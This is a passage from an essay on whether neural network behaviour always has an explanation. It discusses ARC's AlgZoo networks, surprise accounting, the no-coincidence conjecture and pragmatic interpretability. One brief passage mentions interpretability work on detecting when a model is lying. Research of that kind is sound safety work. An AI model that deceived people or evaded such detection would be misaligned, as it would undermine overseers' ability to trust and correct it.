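We can answer three of the four questions about the bracket neuron in the ordinary way. It signals open brackets, it does so through its incoming and outgoing weights, and it took on this role because it learned it faster than the other neuron did. The fourth question, "Why this neuron and not another?", has a causal answer, the larger starting weight, but no functional one. We know this because if we swapped all the starting weights of A and B and trained again in the same way, we would get the same network with the two neurons exchanged. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on having looked for a functional answer and found none.

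A started with the larger weight because a program computed that weight from the seed, say 42, which a programmer chose. She may have had a motive, such as a joke or a habit, but she can't have chosen 42 in order to put the bracket feature in A, because she couldn't have known that it would. Each cause has a further cause, as the causal PSR implies, but none of them gives a functional reason to prefer A.

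The exact size of a weight can be equally arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that a ReLU neuron behaves the same if we multiply its incoming weights and its added weight b by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. So the neuron's function doesn't explain why an incoming weight is 0.8 rather than 1.6. Training doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the starting weights either. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the quantities that such symmetries keep constant when gradient descent takes very small steps. For a ReLU neuron, one such quantity is the sum of the squares of the incoming weights, including b, minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. Weight decay on all these weights shrinks that difference towards zero, so after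 long enough training, the training rule explains the balance between incoming and outgoing weights regardless of the seed.

### What only the history explains

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers pay too little attention to training. She compares them to Europeans before Darwin, who thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, when in fact the cuckoo was exploiting it. Similarly, a researcher may invent a purpose for part of a network that is only a remnant, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. Saphra recommends examining a model at several stages of training, not just at the end.

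In one of her own projects, her coauthors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that handled new data differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in different regions of weight space, but some runs might have been slower and would have reached the better cluster later. The final models alone could not show which explanation was right. The researchers checked earlier stages of training and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some others did move to the better one.

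In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". That is too strong if it covers all four questions, because McDougall's team worked out what head 10.7 does, and much of how it does it, from the finished GPT-2. Saphra is more careful in her own essay, where she accepts that researchers can make simple claims from a finished model, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, and that causal claims require interventions as well as observation.

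Her argument is strongest for structure that has no present function. Gurnee's team was surprised to find many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text. One of the team's five suggestions was that these neurons are remnants of an earlier stage of training, when they were useful. If so, only the training history would explain why they exist. But very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which the team took as evidence for two other suggestions. The neurons may respond to different rare features as well as the common one, or their separate errors may partly cancel when the network combines them. In either case the neurons would still be useful, and a researcher who called them remnants would have missed their function.

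A historical explanation doesn't have to depend on chance. In the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, crude copying came before suppression, and this order may well be the same for every seed. Comparing training runs can separate such regularities from accidents. If the duplicate neurons appeared and lost their use at the same stage in every run, they would have a general explanation in how such models learn, even if their positions in the layer still depended on the seed.

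## A 432-parameter network that is still not understood

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. When researchers can't explain part of a large language model, the reason may be its size or the tools they used to divide it up. Neither is much of a reason with networks this small. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights. They have also put a lot of work into one with 432, but they don't fully understand it.

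### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent longest on networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 1.2, 0.4, 2.0, 0.7, the right answer is the first position. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, works like this:

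1. All activations start at zero: h₀ = 0.
2. Each new number updates them: hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ). The d weights in W_hi determine how each neuron responds to the new number, and the d² weights in W_hh determine how it responds to the previous activations.
3. After the last number, the network computes a logit for each position: logits = W_oh hₙ. W_oh has n × d weights. The position with the highest logit is the answer.

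| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

The numbers in the lists are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so nobody can check every possible list the way Nanda's team could check every pair of numbers for modular addition.

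### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a network is accurate means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, one deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from sample runs. If a network chooses between ten positions, an estimate of 10% is already mechanistic, though very crude.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose a simple argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Someone who relies on sampling will conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate can include only those hundred inputs, so it stays at 100/2ⁿ until someone finds a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. Much like someone who relies on the PSR, the sampler can infer that the result has a reason but doesn't learn what it is.

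One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their error with the error of sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because running the 432-weight network once takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take 29 million, which is trivial for a laptop, and typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network, and calls this the "matching sampling principle".

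The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the places where the explanation relies on something that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

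ARC introduced the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Three explanations of this have very different totals:

- **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR.** Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The total is about 107.
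- **The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half.** Checking this costs 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates, plus the 1 bit for the last gate. Nothing surprising remains, because "A or not A" is always true. The total is 23.

The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random, made the bottom half a negated copy of it, and joined the two with an OR gate. There was no more structure to find, unless some had arisen by chance.

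Nobody designed the structure of a trained network, so ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that selected the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well, training has applied 40 bits of optimisation. ARC defines full understanding as having a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than this number of bits. If the total is larger, the explanation still relies on coincidences that training doesn't account for, so there should be a better one. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

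### Ten weights and forty bits

The two-neuron network only has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC made an ideal version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. Its first neuron ends with the value ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and its second with ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the list 3, 5, these values are 2 and 0. The logit of the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the logit of the second position is −2. The network correctly picks the first position, and it picks the right position whenever the two numbers differ.

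The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but less tidy sizes. ARC explains its accuracy in five steps:

1. Rescale each neuron so that its weight for the new number is +1 or −1, and adjust its other weights so that the output stays the same. This works for any such network, so it costs nothing.
2. Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
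3. Deduce that the second logit minus the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. This follows from step 2 and costs nothing.
4. In four of the regions, check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. This costs 4 bits.
5. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. Here a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. Checking this costs 11 bits per region, or 22.

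The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The same steps predict how often the network fails. It is wrong only between the lines x₀ = x₁ and a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which form a very thin wedge in each of the last two regions. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate should be about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have required tens of thousands of lists.

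ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected this network, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure that amount separately, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on a reasonable guess.

The method doesn't extend to larger networks, because it checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the 432-weight network, 16 neurons over ten steps make 160 on/off switches, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ regions, though many of these combinations will never occur. If each weight is 32 bits, the weights contain 13,824 bits in all, and training can't have applied more optimisation than that. An explanation that used one bit per region would exceed this limit if there were more than 13,824 regions.

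For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries. Its estimates roughly matched those from sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

Checking regions was hopeless for the 432-weight network, so the researchers looked for features. After rescaling the neurons, they found a small group that receives almost no input from the rest. The table describes five neurons, using ARC's numbering, which starts at zero. It also gives the values they would have after the network reads the list 1.2, 0.4, 2.0, 0.7 if the descriptions were exact. "Largest" means zero when all the numbers being compared are negative.

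| Neuron | Approximate role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the newest one | 2.0 |
| 4 | How far the newest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the newest | 1.3 |
| 6 | The same, but leaving out the second-newest number | 0.5 |
| 1 | The same, but leaving out the third-newest number | 1.3 |

The values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to M, the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, neuron 2 takes the value M and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − M), so their sum becomes x if x is larger than M and stays at M otherwise.

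Neurons 6 and 1 compute what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima. These are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. In the example, leaving out 2.0 lowers the maximum to 1.2, which is why neuron 6 is 0.8 below neuron 7. Leaving out 0.4 makes no difference, so neuron 1 equals neuron 7.

The researchers then built a network by hand that finds all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. It is more accurate than the trained network, but it needs 22 neurons, more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't be a copy of it.

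They could not get much further. Most of the other eleven neurons are strongly connected to many others, so there are no more small groups to isolate. Most of the trained neurons also have no known counterpart in the handmade network. Finally, the descriptions are approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that do more complicated things.

That last problem is probably the most serious for estimating accuracy. The roles in the table help explain why the network usually finds the right position. An estimate also has to account for the 4.7% of lists on which it doesn't, and these failures may well depend on the small errors that the descriptions ignore. ARC considers its explanation incomplete because it hasn't led to an adequate estimate.

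### What others have found

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC proposes adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions.

Several partial analyses appeared in the comments when ARC posted AlgZoo on the forum LessWrong. One reader found a formula for the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons:

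a·M + b·max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and a and b depend on how long ago M appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% for some subsets. An exact leave-one-out maximum would fit it too, since leaving out the largest number gives S and leaving out any other gives M. But the reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce this pattern, and hadn't yet looked at most of the other neurons.

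Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and special cases. "Wave" and "bridge" would be filler terms on their own, but Keane also described part of the mechanism. As the network reads the list, its activations follow a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. He also found that ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

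Jacob Hilton, who wrote the AlgZoo post, asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close, and worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once these are known, the ReLUs can be removed and the remaining steps combined into a single table of weights.

However, his calculation follows only the two largest numbers. Keane had found earlier that the network is always right if the other eight are set to zero. Its mistakes seem to come from interference from those eight, so an estimate of the 95.3% figure would have to include them. His analysis helps explain how the network gets answers right, but so far it can't be used to predict the error rate.

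Nobody seems to have published a solution since. ARC has launched a public contest to improve mechanistic estimates, but it concerns MLPs with random weights, on which ARC has made much more progress. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes the activations in each layer by their averages, variances and correlations, with corrections for departures from a bell curve. The method then calculates how the next layer changes these statistics, and so estimates the average output without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

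Those networks have 327,680 weights, over 700 times as many as the AlgZoo network, so the number of weights can't be the main obstacle. The method works because random activations stay close to a bell curve when a layer has many neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from that curve much more important, and that the method wouldn't identify which ones to track. The AlgZoo network also has only 16 neurons and reuses its weights at every step, which ARC expects to make estimation much harder even if the weights are random.

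### Immature methods or no shorter description

The AlgZoo network's weights fit on a page, anyone can run it millions of times, and researchers can measure its accuracy as precisely as they like, so the usual reasons for a gap in an explanation don't apply. The gap may remain because the methods are immature, or because the network has no description much shorter than its list of weights.

Several findings suggest the second possibility. Most of the neurons have dense connections, almost all of them matter, and the tidy handmade design needs six more neurons than the trained network has. Gradient descent may have fit the task into 16 neurons by using each for parts of several computations, so that an accurate account would have to mention nearly every weight. If so, there would be nothing to find at the algorithmic level beyond the few roles ARC has already identified.

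None of this shows that a shorter description doesn't exist. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and no general procedure can compute this length. The program that trained the network is one possible description, but it wouldn't explain how the trained network works, and it might not be much shorter than the 13,824 bits of the weights.

Even if the network has no short description, that wouldn't explain why ARC has no estimate. ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network and as hard for people to read. Random weights have no shorter description either, yet Wu and colleagues can use them to predict a network's average output. ARC's failure is therefore better evidence that the methods are immature than that the network has no shorter description.

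The history of the problem weakly supports the same conclusion. ARC says that interpretability researchers have invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models, and readers of a single post added to its findings. The MLP in the modular addition network also looked like a black box until Yip's team worked out that it performs numerical integration.

But ARC's own researchers are not confident that better methods will soon close the gap. One of them says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of how to describe a network's structure and use it in an estimate, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says it is very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena. But he also thinks it more likely than not that finding an explanation is much harder than finding the phenomenon itself.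 If he is right on both counts, the network could have an explanation that nobody ever finds.

Comparing networks would provide better evidence than more failed attempts on this one. ARC has released five other networks with the same design but different random seeds, so researchers could check whether the dense neurons follow the same pattern in all of them or vary with the seed.

The network is unexplained by ARC's strict standard, but most interpretability researchers would count the roles of the five neurons as a real, if partial, explanation. McDougall's team likewise described the function of head 10.7 without being able to calculate GPT-2's loss from its weights. Even a correct account of all sixteen neurons would fail ARC's test if turning it into an estimate took more computation than sampling. An estimate could also pass the test without anyone understanding the network. ARC accepts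 this, and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

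## Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

The principle of sufficient reason (PSR) can't show that a residue has an algorithmic explanation, because a network's training history already satisfies it. A narrower principle might show this. ARC holds that any behaviour too unlikely to be chance has a reason in the structure that produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand what matters about how networks generalise. Other researchers doubt that a large network has any explanation short enough to grasp, and some have chosen to proceed without an answer.

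### Coincidences too large to accept

Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident of things that nobody has proved, for example that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman reports Gowers's answer that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. In the first million digits of π, we would expect 100,000 threes, give or take about 300. An extra 10,000 would be over thirty times the normal variation, and mathematicians would look for an explanation. They see no reason for π to favour any digit, so they expect all ten digits to appear about equally often.

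A reason of this kind needn't be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good informal argument for this imbalance, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

The principle also differs from ordinary induction, as an ARC researcher explains in the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If π had too many threes in its first million digits, induction would lead us to expect too many in the next million. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, and we would have to find that reason to know whether it will continue.

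A coincidence is outrageous only if it is too unlikely to expect among all the cases considered. Hilton points out that ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of some property, about ten will have it, and we don't need a reason for any of them. Similarly, suppose a researcher compares all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with 50 lists of words and finds a match that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by accident. We would expect about seven such matches in 7,200 comparisons, so this one may be an accident. A match with a one in a billion chance of arising by accident would call for a reason.

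### A conjecture about circuits

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute, so Neyman stated one for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into a string of the same length, and never turns two different inputs into the same output. A circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Computer scientists conjecture that sufficiently deep random circuits are practically indistinguishable from random shufflings of all the strings. If we treat them as random shufflings, we can calculate how often P would hold by chance:

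1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs.
2. Each of them has a probability of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. The probability that none of them does is about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)).
4. For large N, (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e. With N = 2^n, the result is about e^(−2^n).

For n = 10 there are 1,048,576 inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445.

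Hilton's test is to compare this probability with the number of circuits. Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 10 there are more than 10^6,000 such circuits, so we would expect some to have P by luck. But as n grows, the odds against P soon exceed the number of circuits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits and the odds are about 1 in 10^455,000, so we would expect none to have P by luck.

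Some circuits do have P, though. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure of this kind, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, which is meant to point out structure in C. V meets two conditions:

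- If C has P, some advice string makes V accept C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The length of the advice and V's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square, so V cannot try all 2^(2n) inputs.

V doesn't have to prove that C has P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have P, and the untouched bits are the only structure that advice could describe. V will therefore also accept circuits of this kind that lack P, which is fine as long as they are rare among random circuits.

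In the 37% of circuits that have P, the untouched bits explain why P isn't an extraordinary coincidence. They don't explain why one circuit of this kind has P and another doesn't. If the scrambling has no pattern, only a list of what happens to each input can explain that difference.

The 99% also matters because if V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and ARC think is false. NP = coNP is roughly the claim that if short evidence can always confirm the "yes" answers to some type of question, short evidence can also confirm the "no" answers. Here, a single input can show that a circuit lacks P, but showing that it has P requires somehow ruling out every input.

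ARC's post supports the link to coNP with an argument in a footnote. For any circuit C with a one-bit output, we can build a reversible circuit C′ that reads three blocks of bits, x, y and z. C′ leaves z unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips all its bits if C(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output of C′ therefore ends in zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. So C′ has P if C is unsatisfiable, meaning that no x makes C output 1. The footnote mistakenly says "satisfiable", but the argument only works with "unsatisfiable", because recognising unsatisfiable circuits is one of the hardest problems in coNP.

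### No proof and no refutation

Nobody seems to have settled the conjecture as of October 2026, and perhaps nobody ever will. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has P purely by luck. ARC's researchers looked at small circuits with P and found very obvious structure responsible for it, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle what happens in large circuits.

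ARC proved a similar principle for a simpler problem about graphs with three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, this probability is 1%, and the expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a couple of thousand. For large n, a verifier with suitable advice can recognise graphs with vastly more triangles than expected (here, well over ten million) without counting them all. But ARC concluded that such graphs were too simple for the result to be interesting. Another researcher suspects, in informal notes called *refuting NCP*, that the original principle holds for many systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general, though the notes contain no counterexample.

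De Bona also leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but explains in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) why it would be hard to refute. If NP = coNP, a suitable verifier exists and the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which would also settle the open question of whether P = NP.

The same post shows how one might improve on 99%. Call a circuit a look-alike if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. A standard translation between problems turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a look-alike. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit with P, but it rejects a look-alike C unless f(C) is also a look-alike. If each round removes a share δ of the remaining look-alikes, after m rounds the error falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − δ)^m. With δ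 = 0.1, 44 rounds reduce it to about 0.01%.

De Bona has to assume that each round removes at least a fixed share. ARC's researchers saw no particular reason to believe this, though they found the stronger conjecture plausible. The running time may also grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so the method isn't enough to show that NP = coNP.

Boolean circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked which random networks behave enough like random functions to support a similar conjecture. In their analysis, a very wide and deep network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the function applied in each layer is nonlinear and averages zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. The function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range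 from −1 to 1, meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because it is never negative, and the outputs for different inputs become increasingly alike as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes it meet the condition.

The conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As stated, this doesn't seem rare. Each input has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an all-negative output, so we would expect one such input per network. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have none. A verifier can't accept every network with the property and still reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only a fixed half of the entries to be negative would probably repair the conjecture, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) such inputs.

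Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They suggest that the failure of ARC's conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits "can be common" and that we should expect some inside AI models. This evidence would be weak, since even very rare exceptions could refute the conjecture.

### Where reasons give way to chance

ARC's matching sampling principle shows more clearly how much this way of thinking leaves unexplained. The principle is that a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation of a network can do at least as well as sampling. ARC requires the explanation to be no longer than roughly the weights. In an early formulation, an explanation could meet the requirements just by stating the answer. ARC now requires the method to answer questions picked at random from a large family, so that listing all the answers would take too much space.

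ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that reads 100 bits. A simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 for half of all inputs, but the true figure is 49%. With 2^100 inputs, that gap is over 20 trillion times the variation we would expect by chance, so there should be a reason. ARC describes two possibilities:

- **Shared inputs.** The simple calculation treats gates as independent even when they read the same bit. For (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), it gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The true figure is 1/8, because only three different bits have to be 1. Once an explanation points out the shared bit, the method can correct its estimate.
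- **Irrelevant inputs.** Only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then just 1,024 different cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of them, or about 502.

If only ten bits matter, the explanation should include that fact but leave out the 49%, which ARC calls part of the circuit's "unexplainable randomness". The method has to find that number by checking the 1,024 cases. A count of 502 is unremarkable, because chance would typically move it about 16 away from 512.

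The irrelevance of 90 bits thus reduces an outrageous coincidence to an ordinary one, but the explanation goes no further. The output in each case follows from the gates by arithmetic, so the count isn't ontologically brute. But it is relatively brute at the algorithmic level, because no general fact about the circuit explains why it is 502 and not 512. The no-coincidence principle is therefore a version of the principle of sufficient reason that covers only what is too unlikely to be chance. A network could satisfy it and still have many small features with no algorithmic reason.

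Training complicates this because it can select for coincidences. ARC imagines a training process that tries random weights until it finds a network with an unusually high average output. After a million tries, it could well find a one-in-a-million coincidence. The high output would then have a historical reason, which is that the process selected for it, but there might be no algorithmic reason in the network's structure. For a trained network, we therefore have to compare how unlikely a coincidence is with how much selection was behind it, as surprise accounting does.

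### ARC's progress by late 2026

Most of ARC's results concern systems with no learned structure. In 2025 it found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how often a layer of random ReLU neurons outputs only zeros. Wu and colleagues published the method for wide random MLPs in May 2026. ARC had reported substantial progress but no full solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights, and it had no method for recurrent networks with random weights.

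Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He plans to spend the next six months mainly on the research agenda, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its work with language models.

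He also says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". In the comments, a reader claims to have explained the network with 432 weights, but the code is private. The reader's calculated accuracy agrees to six decimal places with an estimate from sampling. It would normally take more than a hundred billion runs for a sampled estimate to get that close to the true accuracy, so the two numbers may well come from the same sample.

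### Reasons that people can understand

ARC's explanations aren't meant for human readers. Christiano expects an explanation of a chess-playing network to predict how often the network will beat another program from a given position, but nobody could learn the rules of chess by reading the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about what humans can understand. On the strong version, "everything important" for the behaviour of certain intelligences is "human-understandable". On the weak version, most of their important behaviour is. In both versions, these intelligences must have "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", which for neural networks roughly means that they have learned to generalise.

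The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms at all. A concept that a machine uses and people don't yet understand isn't necessarily alien, because people may be able to learn it with effort, better notation or a good teacher. If a network depended on many alien concepts, its algorithm would be a "mysterian" fact in Vintiadis's sense, one that has an explanation people can't understand.

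Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the physicist David Deutsch's view that explanation is universal in the way that computation is. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind that can explain things can likewise understand whatever another such mind understands. But people can already simulate a neural network with pencil and paper, and doing so doesn't help them understand it, so the universality of simulation is poor evidence that understanding is universal.

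Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave others to define the complexity class and what counts as "most" behaviour. They argue instead that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version holds. That may be right if success means explaining networks as a whole, but McDougall's team found out what head 10.7 does without knowing whether people could understand most of GPT-2. The principle also covers less than its name suggests, because it concerns what a network uses to generalise. Memorised facts therefore seem to fall outside it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation at maximum precision would include a lot of noise.

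### Computation without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility suggests a less hopeful view. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome, an idea close to Bedau's weak emergence. Wolfram's examples include Rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, but the pattern that grows from a single black cell looks random in places, and nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting it. In a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram argued that trained networks are similar because training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together, as a builder might make a wall from irregular stones. If so, there may be little to say about how a network works beyond the fact that it works.

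A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* used Wolfram's idea to argue against ARC that most true statements have no better explanation than that someone checked them. The reader added that mathematicians overlook this because they study things they find beautiful. For example, an arbitrary program that has run for 15,000 steps without stopping may never stop, and there may be no reason why.

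Hilton's test answers part of this objection, because it isn't surprising that some programs never stop. Similarly, it wouldn't be surprising if about half the cells in the middle column of Rule 30 were black, because we would expect the same from random colours. If 60% were black in the long run, that would need a reason. Irreducible processes often look random, and the no-coincidence principle doesn't require a reason for behaviour that looks random.

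Wolfram's account of training is harder to answer, since training can select for luck. But a rough calculation limits how much luck can explain. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits. Even if training had picked the luckiest of all possible settings, luck could hardly reduce the number of bits needed to predict the training text by more than 1.6 trillion. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits per token. If the trained model needs only 3, it saves about 126 trillion bits over ten trillion tokens, nearly 80 times that limit. It must be exploiting regularities in the text, so its low loss has a reason, though that reason could take as many bits to state as the weights.

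### Too long to read

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's main objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) concerns length. They doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compare networks with other complex systems, such as the weather, where many small interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. The model in the calculation above has 200 gigabytes of weights. A 500-page book holds about a megabyte of text, so a book of that length explaining the model would be about 200,000 times smaller than the weights.

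This is a convincing argument against the possibility of a complete explanation that people could read, and so against the strong version of Explanatory Optimism. It doesn't count against ARC's claim, because ARC allows explanations as long as the network. It also doesn't show that particular behaviours lack short explanations. Three steps describe most of what head 10.7 in GPT-2 does, although McDougall's team had to fit extra numbers for every token to raise their score on the strictest test. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably expect this pattern, in which a short rule covers the main effect and the rest requires a long list.

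### Working without a verdict

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. They did so without first settling whether every surprising behaviour has a reason, and they didn't claim that the missing explanations don't exist. They preferred problems where they could measure whether their work helped, and tried simple methods first. A test that reliably detects when a model is lying, for example, would be useful whether or not anyone can explain the rest of the model's activations.

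Christiano thinks ARC's agenda and other ambitious work are both "extremely hard", and says he understands why people try something more pragmatic. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks the field was wrong to largely give up on ambitious work. The commenter argues that researchers can start with a full understanding of small models and simplify it as they move to larger ones, but can't recover fundamentals they never had.

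A pragmatic team doesn't have to decide whether what remains unexplained is a brute fact or a gap, but it does have to estimate how likely each is. If it leaves a component unexplained, it is betting that its time is better spent elsewhere.

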